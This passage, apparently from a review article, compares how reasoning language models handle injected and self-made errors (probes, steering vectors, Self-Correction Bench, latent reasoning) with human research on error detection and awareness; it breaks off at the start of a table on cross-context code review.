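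None of the ordinary models expressed doubt in any of its 258 outputs. In people, an error that changes later behaviour without being reported counts as implicit error detection. Goel and colleagues found that the models didn't report the errors, but found no sign that the detected information changed the models' behaviour, and they claim only that it can be decoded. Regenerating the corrupted answer reduced how often the probe fired from 96–100% of cases to 32–39%, but did not improve accuracy. Regeneration changed the text as well as the activations, so this result can't isolate the effect of the signal.

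The signal in this experiment is also easy to explain as an assessment of content. A program had inserted the false answer into the text, so the model's own calculation had not gone wrong. A probe that detects the false answer may be picking up a mismatch between question and answer that any competent reader could find.

### Right answers after wrong traces

Some models behave differently from what their traces suggest. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) injected arithmetic errors into the traces of Qwen3-4B and three distilled versions of R1. After the trace, these models write a final answer with a short worked solution, which the researchers checked separately from the trace.

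In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The injected text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The largest R1 model continued from there, subtracted 6 from 16, and finished its thinking with an answer of $20. In its final answer, it used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning the discrepancy.

On GSM8K-Error, a set of grade-school problems with injected errors, the R1 models reached the right final answer after a wrong trace in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6%. On harder problems, they reached the right answer after a wrong trace in 41–59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the trace in 42.7% of the grade-school cases and reached the right answer after a wrong trace in 20.1%.

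Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally. A simpler explanation is that the model works out the solution again when it writes the final answer. A model that recalculates 3 + 4 will get 7 even if it never registered that the earlier 6 was wrong.

The researchers tested two versions of this rival explanation. To check for memorised answers, they rewrote the problems with new numbers and contexts, and silent recovery remained at 49–72%. To check whether the models were ignoring the trace, they varied the set-up. The table gives the share of grade-school problems with a right final answer after a wrong trace:

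| Set-up | R1 8B | R1 14B | R1 32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model finishes the trace | 55% | 77% | 74% | 20% |
| Thinking ends right after the error | 67% | 78% | 80% | 81% |
| Question hidden | 41% | 62% | 67% | 12% |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above," | 32% | 55% | 63% | 12% |

The models can recover with the question hidden, so they don't need to return to it. But a trace can repeat the numbers in the problem. In the egg example, it contained the 16, the 3, the 4 and the price, which is everything needed to redo the calculation. Recovery rates were highest when the thinking ended right after the error, and the rate for Qwen3-4B quadrupled. This fits recalculation well, since the model then has to solve the rest of the problem in its answer anyway. These experiments make memorisation and complete disregard of the trace unlikely as general explanations, but they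 don't rule out that the model reads the trace and redoes its arithmetic.

When Phan and colleagues left the traces unaltered, so that any errors were the models' own, silent recovery was rare. It occurred in 1.9% of all traces for the smallest R1 model on grade-school problems and in less than 1% in every other case. Most of these traces, however, contained no mistake to recover from. Among traces that reached a wrong conclusion, the recovery rate was between 0% and 11%, still far below the rates for injected errors.

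Recalculation would explain this difference. A model that made an error because the problem was hard for it will probably make another in the final answer. The injected errors were simple slips in problems that the R1 models usually solved (the original trace and answer were both correct in 82–94% of grade-school cases). An internal error detector might also work only on easy slips, so the result does not rule out detection. Either way, high rates of silent recovery after injected errors do not show how models handle their own errors.

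### A vector that makes models more critical

The stronger evidence for an error signal that models can use comes from steering. Phan and colleagues took 1,000 grade-school problems and compared activations in two kinds of run, both ending in the right answer. In one the trace was correct, and in the other the model had recovered silently from an injected error. The "critique vector" is the average difference:

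$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{recovered}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{correct trace}})$$

When they projected this vector onto the vocabulary, the highest-scoring words included "Wait", "but" and "however" for the largest R1 model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B. Adding the vector while Qwen3-4B worked on GSM8K-Error raised its accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

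Every trace in that set contains an error, so a model could improve just by becoming more willing to disagree with its trace. ProcessBench is a fairer test because it includes both correct and flawed solutions, annotated by humans, and the model has to find the first mistake or report that there is none. Adding the vector improved accuracy on the flawed solutions by about 5%, but in some cases, including Qwen3-4B, it lowered accuracy on the correct ones. Overall accuracy rose by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and by similar amounts for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter R1 models, so the vector seems to make models slightly better at distinguishing flawed solutions from correct ones, as well as more critical.

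It is less clear what the vector represents. The researchers averaged activations over the tokens of the final answer, where a recovered answer contradicts the trace and an ordinary one agrees with it. The vector may therefore partly encode this contradiction, which arises only after the model has written a different result. They also tried to rule out that a probe trained on the same two kinds of run responds only to the corrupted trace. The probe classified almost all recovered runs as recovered, but it did the same for 64–68% of runs in which the model had not recovered. A probe that responded only to recovery would have classified most of those as not recovered.

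These results may differ from those of Yuan and colleagues, who found a signal that predicts errors but couldn't use it to fix them, because the two groups steered along different directions. Yuan and colleagues used the direction that best predicted failure, but a direction can predict failure without influencing it. Phan and colleagues took their direction from runs in which the model had overcome an error, and chose the layer where adding and subtracting it made the largest difference to accuracy.

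They also measured different outcomes. Yuan and colleagues tried to make models solve ordinary problems they would otherwise get wrong, while Phan and colleagues saw their largest effects on injected errors that the models could repair. The critique vector also did little on ordinary benchmarks, where the two studies are easier to compare. It raised the 14-billion-parameter R1 model's score from 94.2% to 95.6% on MATH-500 but lowered it from 71.3% to 70.3% on grade-school problems. Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 fell from 93.0% to 92.8%.

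The findings are compatible because models can contain one direction that predicts failure and another that makes them more critical, while neither helps much when the model lacks the ability to solve the problem. Phan and colleagues provide evidence that models can use something like the critique vector, but they do not establish that it normally triggers revisions, because adding a vector from outside can change behaviour in ways that the model's own activations rarely do.

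### Changing an answer without words

Models that reason in vectors can also change their answers. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* found this in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give. The study tracked these answers over 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions, and counted a reversal when one option led for at least three consecutive passes and the model later settled on another.

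When asked how biologists classify starfish, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". In 72% of reversals, the option it abandoned was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The second closest accounted for 22% and the least similar for 6%. Because these three shares add up to 100%, the chance rate for each is a third, not the quarter that the paper uses. The 72% is still far above that. Huginn also answered correctly 34% more often on questions with reversals than on the rest.

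The paper concludes that the model can "be wrong, notice, and recover", but its data do not establish that an error signal drives the reversals. Only 52% of reversals ended on the correct option, so nearly half replaced one wrong answer with another. A model could also change its answer simply because later passes take more of the question into account. Associations with the word "starfish" might dominate at first and biological facts later, without any internal state that registers "fish" as an error.

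### Which error states a model could report

Research on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, suggests a possible reason why a model could use an error signal and still state high confidence in wrong answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a method for finding internal states that a model can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the activations that, averaged over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. A small number of these directions are active at any time, and the researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that these directions make up.

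In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its representation of that item for that of another item. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, which held only about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

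Information outside the J-space can still guide what the model writes. When Claude continued a story set in the past, it chose suitable words although "past" never appeared in the J-space. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the story took place. An error signal could similarly make a re-check more likely while barely affecting stated confidence. The high confidence that Yuan and colleagues recorded is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal, or that it conceals anything, since the information may never have reached a form the model could report.

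The experiments on report used concepts such as sports and countries, not mistakes in the model's reasoning. Two other observations come closer to error states. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, "ERROR" appears in the J-space when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, although the bug is in someone else's text. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something and the forbidden concept became active anyway, "damn" and "failure" often appeared too.

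The second case is a better candidate for self-directed information than anything in the probe studies, because the failure is in the model's control of its own activations rather than in the text. Anthropic writes that it is "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". The caution is warranted because people often write about failing to suppress a thought, and a model trained on their accounts could associate the instruction with failure whether or not it had detected its own failure. Comparing trials where Claude failed with trials where it succeeded under the same instruction would help separate these possibilities.

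None of the probe and steering studies provides comparable evidence. The injected errors that Goel and colleagues detected were false statements in the text. The critique vector helped the model detect mistakes in solutions it had not written, so at least part of its effect is on how the model evaluates text in general. A difficulty signal is closer to being about the model, since a problem can be hard for one model and easy for another. But even a probe that measured exactly how hard a problem was for one model would not show that the model treats the difficulty as its own. To test that, researchers would have to change the signal while keeping the text constant, and see whether the model starts to distrust its own calculation.

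## Error detection and error awareness in humans

People also register errors they do not report. In implicit error detection, an unreported error still changes later processing or behaviour. Error awareness means the person can report the error. Both terms describe what researchers can observe, so a participant who accurately reports her errors counts as aware of them, regardless of what she experiences. Experiments have separated implicit detection from awareness in several ways, and the results help in judging what an error signal in a model might indicate.

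### Two brain responses to errors

Most of these experiments use tasks so simple that people make mistakes mainly because they are hurrying. In the flanker task, participants see a row of letters and respond to the middle one while ignoring its neighbours, the flankers. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) describes a version in which participants respond to H with the left hand and S with the right. HHHHH is easy because every letter calls for the same hand. In SSHSS, the flankers call for the wrong hand, and people respond more slowly and make more mistakes.

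People usually know when they have pressed the wrong key. Yeung and colleagues cite a study by Patrick Rabbitt in which young adults signalled 79% of their errors when they had a second to do so, taking about 700 milliseconds on average. When the next stimulus appeared 150 milliseconds after the error, they signalled only 56%. Correcting an error by pressing the right key took about 250 milliseconds. In other experiments, people often made such corrections even when researchers had told them not to.

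Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages from the brain. A single trial is too noisy to show much, so researchers align many trials to the key press, average them, and compare errors with correct responses. On error trials, the voltage dips over the front and centre of the head. This dip, called the error-related negativity, starts around the time of the wrong response and peaks within about 100 milliseconds. Its most likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A later rise in voltage, called the error positivity, appears further back on the head about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the response.

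### Errors that people do not notice

Researchers can study unnoticed errors with the antisaccade task, in which a spot appears on one side of a screen and the participant has to look to the other side. Sometimes her eyes jump to the spot before moving to the correct side, often without her noticing the error. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) recorded brain responses during this task and asked participants to judge their accuracy on each trial. The error-related negativity appeared whether or not participants had noticed the error, while the error positivity was much larger after errors they had noticed. Participants also slowed down after noticed errors but not after unnoticed ones.

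These results suggest that the early response reflects implicit detection and the later one, the error positivity, reflects awareness. The evidence for the later response has held up well. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, discuss an experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which participants pressed a button as soon as they noticed an error. The timing of the error positivity was more closely tied to the button press than to the error itself, and the researchers could use the error positivity to predict the press well before it happened.

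The link between the early response and awareness is disputed. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020) cites seven studies that found no link and four that found one. Part of the disagreement may come from how participants report their errors. Some studies require a judgement after every trial. In others, participants press a button only when they notice an error, which may make them less inclined to report doubtful cases. Researchers would then count some half-noticed errors as unnoticed.

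The link may also depend on the task. Studies that find one often use blurred or briefly shown stimuli. On some of these trials, the participant never works out the right answer, which could both weaken her early response and leave her unable to report the error. Awareness would then correlate with the early response even if it didn't depend on it.

### Awareness when the early response is weak or absent

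Studying people with brain damage is one way around this problem. In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) tested seven men with damage centred on the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The comparison groups were seven healthy men and seven men with damage outside the frontal lobes. Participants did a flanker task with arrowheads and said "giusto" (correct) or "sbagliato" (wrong) after each response. The detection score below combines hits and false alarms; guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100.

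| Group | Early response, errors minus correct trials | Detection score | Change in accuracy after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the front of the cingulate | −1.8 microvolts | 97.7 | −1.8 points |
| Healthy | −9.6 microvolts | 99.0 | +3.7 points |
| Damage elsewhere | −10.6 microvolts | 97.7 | +3.5 points |

In the first group, the early signal barely differed between errors and correct responses, yet these patients reported their errors about as well as the other groups and slowed down about as much after them. Unlike both other groups, though, they didn't become more accurate on the next trial. The early signal may therefore help people adjust their behaviour, even though they can report errors without it. This conclusion is tentative because there were only seven patients.

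The patients' early dip after errors was about as large as in the other groups, but a similar dip also followed their correct responses. If people became aware of an error by registering this dip, the patients should have called many correct responses wrong, and they didn't.

Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, gave healthy participants a flanker task with three keys, in which the flankers were always assigned to a different key from the target. On a third of trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the target, so no response could be correct and participants had to guess. They knew that responding to the flankers was always an error. A participant who pressed the flankers' key could therefore know that she was wrong without knowing what would have been right. After each response, participants pressed a key for "correct",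 "error" or "unsure".

The main analysis includes only the 21 of 33 participants who reported more than 40% of these flanker errors. They reported 81.6% of their flanker errors when there was no target, about the same as when the target was visible (84.0%). When they guessed one of the other two keys, they answered "unsure" 93% of the time. The errors they reported without a target produced a clear error positivity of 2.43 microvolts. In the early time window, the difference from correct trials was 0.08 microvolts, indistinguishable from zero.

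The evidence that the early response was completely absent is weaker. Trials without a target had no correct responses for comparison, so the researchers used correct trials on which the target had been visible for 133 milliseconds. When they instead used correct trials with a target visible for 250 milliseconds, they found a small but statistically significant dip of 0.55 microvolts, which they attribute to differences between the two sets of correct trials. The early response without a target was also not significantly smaller than the already weak response with the briefly visible target. It is safer to conclude that people can become aware of an error when the early response is at most very small, which agrees with the lesion study.

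Dumsky and colleagues describe participants' awareness of these errors as an inference from the rule that responding to the flankers is always wrong. A bystander who knew the rule and saw both the screen and the key press could have reached the same conclusion. So people can become aware of an error by evaluating what they did, without special information about their own processing. On the content reading, a model evaluates its text in much the same way.

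The other 12 participants missed most of these errors but detected errors about as well as the rest when the target was visible. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that these participants relied more on the brain's activation of the correct response, which could not occur without a target. If so, two people can both correctly report an error but detect it in different ways.

### Conflict between two responses

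The conflict-monitoring account gives one explanation of why the early response should depend on the correct answer. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, set out the general theory, and Yeung and colleagues applied it in detail to the error-related negativity. They propose that the anterior cingulate cortex measures response conflict, which arises when two incompatible responses are active at the same time. With two possible responses, the model's measure of conflict is proportional to the product of their activations:

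$$C = a_H \times a_S$$

Here $a_H$ is the activation of the response to H and $a_S$ that of the response to S. The product is large only when both are active. Suppose the participant sees SSHSS, so that H is correct. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern that the theory predicts:

| Trial and moment | $a_H$ | $a_S$ | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response, just before the press | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
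| Correct response, just after | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Error, just before the press | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Error, just after | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

On the correct trial, the competition between the two responses is nearly over by the time the participant presses the key. On the error trial, she responds too early, when the flankers have activated the S response and the target has had little effect. Her brain continues to process the letters after the press, so the activation of H rises while S is still active, and conflict peaks just after the error. A detector that signalled an error whenever conflict after the press exceeded 0.25 would catch this error and would not flag the correct response.

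Rabbitt and a colleague had earlier compared this process to a committee in which late votes overturn a hasty decision. They reasoned that people should correct more errors if they can see the stimulus for longer, and an experiment confirmed this prediction. Continued processing also explains why corrections can be so fast. The person was already preparing the correct response when they pressed the wrong key, so no separate process has to find the error first.

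People show a larger error-related negativity when they make an error on HHHHH than on SSHSS, which seemed to contradict the theory because HHHHH should cause less conflict. Yeung and colleagues reproduced this result in simulations. When someone presses S in response to HHHHH, all five letters then support the right answer, so $a_H$ might reach 0.8 while $a_S$ is still 0.6. The conflict would be 0.48, higher than after the error on SSHSS. The theory also predicts little conflict after errors on the trials without a target in Dumsky and colleagues' experiment, because nothing on the screen activates a correct response. Other theories also fit the result on those trials, including the view that the brain compares the response it made with the correct one.

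The simulated detector needs only two activations and a threshold, so a simple circuit could do the same job. It doesn't require information about which response was correct, and it has no representation of a self that made the error. But the conflict it measures depends on the participant's processing, since the same letters can produce high conflict on one trial and low conflict on the next. Much like the SAT solver's record of its own guesses, this is a minimal kind of self-monitoring that requires no thought about one's own mind. If the theory is right, part of human error detection works this way, and the results of Dumsky and colleagues suggest that people can also become aware of errors without it.

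### Typing errors that the screen hid

In a flanker task, participants can judge only their own key press. Typing also produces a visible result, which a computer can change so that it doesn't match what was typed. Logan and Crump (2010) had skilled typists type words while a program secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly.

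| Keystrokes | Screen | Slower typing afterwards | What typists tended to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | No | Correct |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Error |
| Wrong | Correct (program fixed the error) | Yes | Correct |
| Correct | Wrong (program inserted an error) | No | Error |

Typists tended to take credit for the program's corrections and blame for the errors it inserted. But they slowed down after their own errors, even when the program had corrected them on screen, and did not slow down after inserted ones. According to Science News' *The fingers don’t lie*, Logan regards the slowing as a kind of automatic assessment and suggests that a lower system does the typing while a higher one assigns credit and blame.

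The slowing after hidden errors meets the definition of implicit error detection, but that definition is broad. A wrong keystroke might disturb the sequence of finger movements and delay the next key without the brain registering an error. The typists' reports are easier to interpret. When asked whether they had made an error, the typists relied mainly on the text in front of them, even though their own movements were better evidence, so their reports about themselves were largely judgements of content.

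### How speakers catch their own errors

Speech is closer to a written trace, since speakers produce words one after another and often interrupt themselves to replace one. Someone giving directions might say "turn right, sorry, left at the bakery". Researchers disagree about how speakers catch such mistakes.

In Willem Levelt's perceptual loop theory, speakers detect their own errors with the same system they use to understand other people. A speaker who says "right" by mistake hears the word, understands it, and notices that it isn't what she meant. *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* (2020) describes two such loops. An outer loop monitors what the speaker has said aloud, and an inner loop monitors inner speech before she says it. Both rely on comprehension, so the theory does not need a separate system for detecting one's own errors.

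*Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (Nozari, Dell and Schwartz, 2011) proposes that speakers can also detect errors from conflict within the system that produces speech. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (2020) explains that conflict in this account depends on how active the competing options are. If "left" has an activation of 0.5 and "right" 0.6 as the speaker chooses a word, the product of the two activations is 0.30. If "left" has 0.9 and "right" 0.1, it is only 0.09. High conflict is a sign that an error is likely, but the speaker may still choose the right word. On this account, comprehension still helps speakers monitor what they have said aloud.

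The dispute continues in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, where Roelofs (2020) defends the comprehension theory against three arguments and argues that none is conclusive. The first is that listening to inner and spoken words at the same time should cause interference. The second is that how well people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, understand speech does not always match how well they catch their own errors, although the theory holds that one depends on the other. The third is that speech errors also produce an error-related negativity, which suggests a general conflict detector.

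Part of the disagreement is about consciousness. In *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, Roelofs (2020) writes that comprehension-based monitoring is defined by its use of the comprehension system, not by being conscious or deliberate. If so, a speaker could detect an error through comprehension and correct it without being aware of it.

The two theories resemble the two readings of a reasoning model's revisions. The perceptual loop is close to the content reading, because the speaker evaluates her words as she would evaluate anyone's, while the conflict account relies on a signal from the process that produced them. The perceptual loop doesn't fit the content reading exactly, because the speaker can also compare her words with what she intended to say, which is information about her own mind. This comparison can show her that "turn right" was a slip,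 whereas a stranger would have to know the way to tell. A model solving a maths problem needs an equivalent of this intention less often, because it can usually check a step against the problem itself.

Speech researchers call both processes self-monitoring. By their definition, a reasoning model that re-reads its trace and finds a mistake is monitoring itself, even if it treats the trace as it would someone else's text. The self-monitoring reading uses a narrower definition that excludes this case.

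### Comparing people with reasoning models

The early brain response to unnoticed errors most closely parallels the information about errors that probes find in a model's activations. In both cases, researchers can detect something about an error that the subject doesn't report. In Maier and colleagues' patients, the early signal no longer distinguished errors from correct responses, and accuracy did not improve after errors, which is some evidence that people use the signal.

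But a probe is built by the experimenter and may combine information that the model never combines. The error-related negativity, by contrast, shows up in a simple average at a known place and time. The error positivity became a marker of awareness because it tracked what people reported, whereas correctness probes predict whether an answer is wrong, so even a very accurate one is not a marker of awareness.

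The definition of implicit error detection also needs to be stricter for models. An error in a trace always changes later processing, because it is part of the input to every later token. Taken literally, the definition would therefore count every error as detected. A better definition would require the change to depend on the step being wrong, as when OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often after an arithmetic error than after the correct version of the same solution.

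Researchers in these studies ask participants, often after every trial, whether they made an error, so they can count both hits and false alarms. In Dumsky and colleagues' trials with a visible target, participants in the main analysis reported 85% of their errors and called only 0.53% of their correct responses errors. This gives a $d'$ of about 3.6, compared with 1.29 for OLMo-3's "waits". The comparison is rough because recognising a wrong key press is much easier than finding an error in a calculation, and "wait" is not a direct report of an error.

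A model's "I made a mistake" may also be learned phrasing. People learn these words from others too, and the typists show that a sincere human report can be wrong about who made an error. Human reports are useful evidence when they match real errors and avoid false alarms, and researchers can test models' reports the same way. Even a report that passes this test can rest on either kind of information, as Dumsky and colleagues' participants illustrate.

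People often take longer to make their next response after an error. Maier and colleagues measured an average delay of 39 milliseconds across their three groups. The evidence on whether this slowing requires awareness of the error is mixed. Participants in the eye-movement study slowed only after errors they had noticed, while typists slowed after errors they denied making. Kirschner and colleagues cite other studies that found no slowing, or faster responses, after errors.

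A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token, so it can take longer only by writing more tokens. Longer reasoning after an error is therefore the nearest equivalent to a person slowing down after one. Taking longer doesn't guarantee a better result in either case. The patients with cingulate damage slowed down without becoming more accurate, and when Muennighoff and colleagues made their model continue reasoning without a cue, it solved fewer problems.

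People can correct an error before they report it, and even without noticing it. Similarly, the models that reached the right final answer after a wrong trace did so without mentioning the discrepancy. Recalculation could explain those cases, and the human research makes that explanation more plausible, because people can reach a correct response through continued processing without first recognizing the error.

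The mechanism differs between people and transformers, though. In a person, the processing that led to the error continues after the response, and conflict rises as the correct answer becomes more active. In a transformer, the activations at the equals sign in "17 × 24 =" do not change once computed. If a later token's activations represent 408, they can conflict with the 398 already written, but only as a new calculation compared with existing text. This comparison is re-evaluation of content, which is closer to Levelt's outer loop than to the early brain response.

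Competition between possible answers at the equals sign would be a closer equivalent to the conflict signal. In the earlier example, where 408 had a probability of 0.5 and 398 had 0.3, the product of the two would be 0.15. It would be only about 0.01 if the probabilities had been 0.98 and 0.01. Yan and colleagues found that entropy was somewhat higher before re-checks, which is consistent with such a signal but doesn't establish that the model compares competing answers in this way.

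The typists' slowing has no equivalent in a model, because a model has no record of writing "398" apart from the text. A typist's movements leave effects in her brain and body that don't depend on the screen, so her typing can slow after a real error even when the screen doesn't show it.

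## Errors a model made versus errors it is shown

If a reasoning model had evidence about its own calculations beyond what appears in the text, as a typist has from her finger movements, it could treat its own error differently from the same error in someone else's work. A model that only evaluates content would have no reason to, since "17 × 24 = 398" is false whoever wrote it. To test for this difference, researchers have presented the same error as either the model's own or someone else's.

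A model could be better or worse at catching its own errors than errors it is shown. Information about its own processing should help it catch its own. But it might also judge its own work more leniently, as people often do, and that would be a bias, not a sign of extra information.

### The same error in two turns

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error in either the model's turn or the user's. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's turn begins with "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn.

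Tsui measures the difference with a ratio:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user's turn})}$$

Each $P$ is the share of problems on which the model gets the final answer right despite the error. On 1,313 grade-school maths problems with faulty worked solutions, Llama-3.1-8B got the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.971. A model that did equally well in both positions would score 0, and one that did better with errors in its own turn would score below 0.

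Across 14 open models, none of them reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui also tried adding "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives average accuracy:

| Problems | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
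| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models could answer the trivial questions. Even Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, got only 42.7% of them right when the wrong answer was in its own turn, compared with 99.7% when it was in the user's turn.

The models treat the same false statement differently in the two versions, but this may not refute the content reading, because the versions also differ in what the model would normally write next. After a user's message, the model has to reply, and it can reach the right answer by solving the problem afresh, without judging the user's attempt. When its own turn already contains a complete answer, the model would normally end the turn, as the model in Tsui's example does after "The answer is 3".

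Tsui acknowledges that role and position change together in this design, and limits the claim to "conversational role rather than authorship". The tested models hadn't made any of the errors themselves. GPT-4.1 wrote the errors in the grade-school set, for example, and those in the harder set came from an existing collection of model-written solutions.

### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because fine-tuning examples are mostly polished answers. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "But" or "However". In two collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words, though reasoning traces are also much longer.

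A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of them not about maths, and the model's blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn, and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's turn. The fall also makes the blind spot smaller, but even if accuracy on user-turn errors had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have dropped from 0.971 to 0.443.

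Tsui then looked for the cause inside two models, using the average difference in activations at the last token of the error:

$$\mathbf{d} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{model's turn}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{user's turn}})$$

Subtracting $\mathbf{d}$ from the activations moves them towards what they would be if the error were in the user's turn. When Tsui subtracted three times this vector, Llama's accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length had no effect, and adding $\mathbf{d}$ lowered accuracy to zero. The text stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that the model's representation of conversational role affects whether it corrects an error.

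That representation may encode only whether a reply is due. When Tsui subtracted five times the vector, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting the error, as if the text above were a user's message. "Wait" works differently, since appending it barely moved the activations along $\mathbf{d}$. Its large effect on accuracy also doesn't show that the models had noticed the errors, because "Wait" always followed a mistake in these tests.

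### Reasoning models and natural errors

Tsui reports that reasoning models have a small or negative blind spot. The distilled R1 model with 70 billion parameters solved 91.6% of the grade-school problems with the error in its own turn and 88.9% with the error in the user's turn, so its blind spot was −0.03. One exception is the 8-billion-parameter version, which solved 90.6% of the trivial questions with the error in the user's turn but only 46.2% with the error in its own.

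Users can switch Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode on and off, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. When the model's own turn contained an error, its average accuracy was 11.7% with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 86.8%. The model could therefore fix these errors in both modes, and reasoning mode mainly made it more likely to continue and do so.

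The content reading and the self-monitoring reading both predict that a model will treat an error the same way in either position. The self-monitoring reading predicts this because someone else wrote the error in both cases, so the model had no faulty calculation of its own to monitor. Separating the two readings requires natural errors, which the model made itself.

In a small check on three non-reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Tsui took natural errors that each model had left uncorrected in its own solutions and presented them to the same model in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. The blind-spot formula is of no use here because Tsui selected errors that the models had failed to correct, so their accuracy in their own turn is zero by definition.

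Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch. Some of these successes may be luck, since a second attempt sometimes works even when the model hasn't noticed anything wrong with the first. The percentages are far below the 65.2% that Llama achieved on injected errors in the user's turn. Presenting one of these models' own errors as someone else's rarely helps, probably because the models lack the ability to fix most of the errors they make. Phan and colleagues' R1 models similarly recovered from injected errors much more often than from their own.

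### Continuing an irrelevant train of thought

Injected text can also be wrong as a whole. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave five distilled R1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, four kinds of unhelpful text:

- rambling that contained nothing about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
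- a wrong solution to the right question

The researchers first asked the models to judge these texts. The larger models were nearly perfect at recognising reasoning about an unrelated question. The researchers then inserted the same texts at the start of the models' own thinking and let them continue. Accuracy fell for all four kinds of text, by up to 92% of its original level. For example, a model might recognise that a passage about photosynthesis did not answer a question about polynomials, but still carry on about photosynthesis when the passage was in its own thinking.

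Yang and colleagues inserted the first tenth of an unrelated train of thought into the largest model's reasoning, then read 30 of its failures. In 28 of them, the model continued with the unrelated topic. In 29, it had at least one "aha moment", but only rechecked details within the wrong problem. These models can revise individual steps repeatedly without noticing that their whole line of reasoning is off topic. Larger models also did worse with these short insertions, and the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest.

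The comparison between judging and continuing isn't entirely fair, because the judging prompt specified what to look for. For unrelated reasoning, the models were asked whether the text solved the given question or a different one. When the models continued from the inserted text, a general instruction to find and correct mistakes changed their accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised it by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and full-length reasoning about an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points for other inserted text. Even with the larger gains, accuracy was at most about half of what the models achieved without inserted text.

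Wrong solutions do not fit the pattern, because the models were poor at identifying them even when asked. The models may have failed to recover from them simply because they did not detect the error.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to re-evaluate their reasoning is "far from a general 'meta-cognitive' awareness". The result is an equal problem for the view that models re-evaluate content, because a model that regularly compared its thinking with the question would have noticed the text about photosynthesis. These models can evaluate content, but often do not evaluate the text they are continuing.

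### Reviewing in a fresh session

If a model is more lenient toward text in its own turn, it might judge that text more fairly in a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five injected errors. The study scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that are real with the share of real errors found.

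| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
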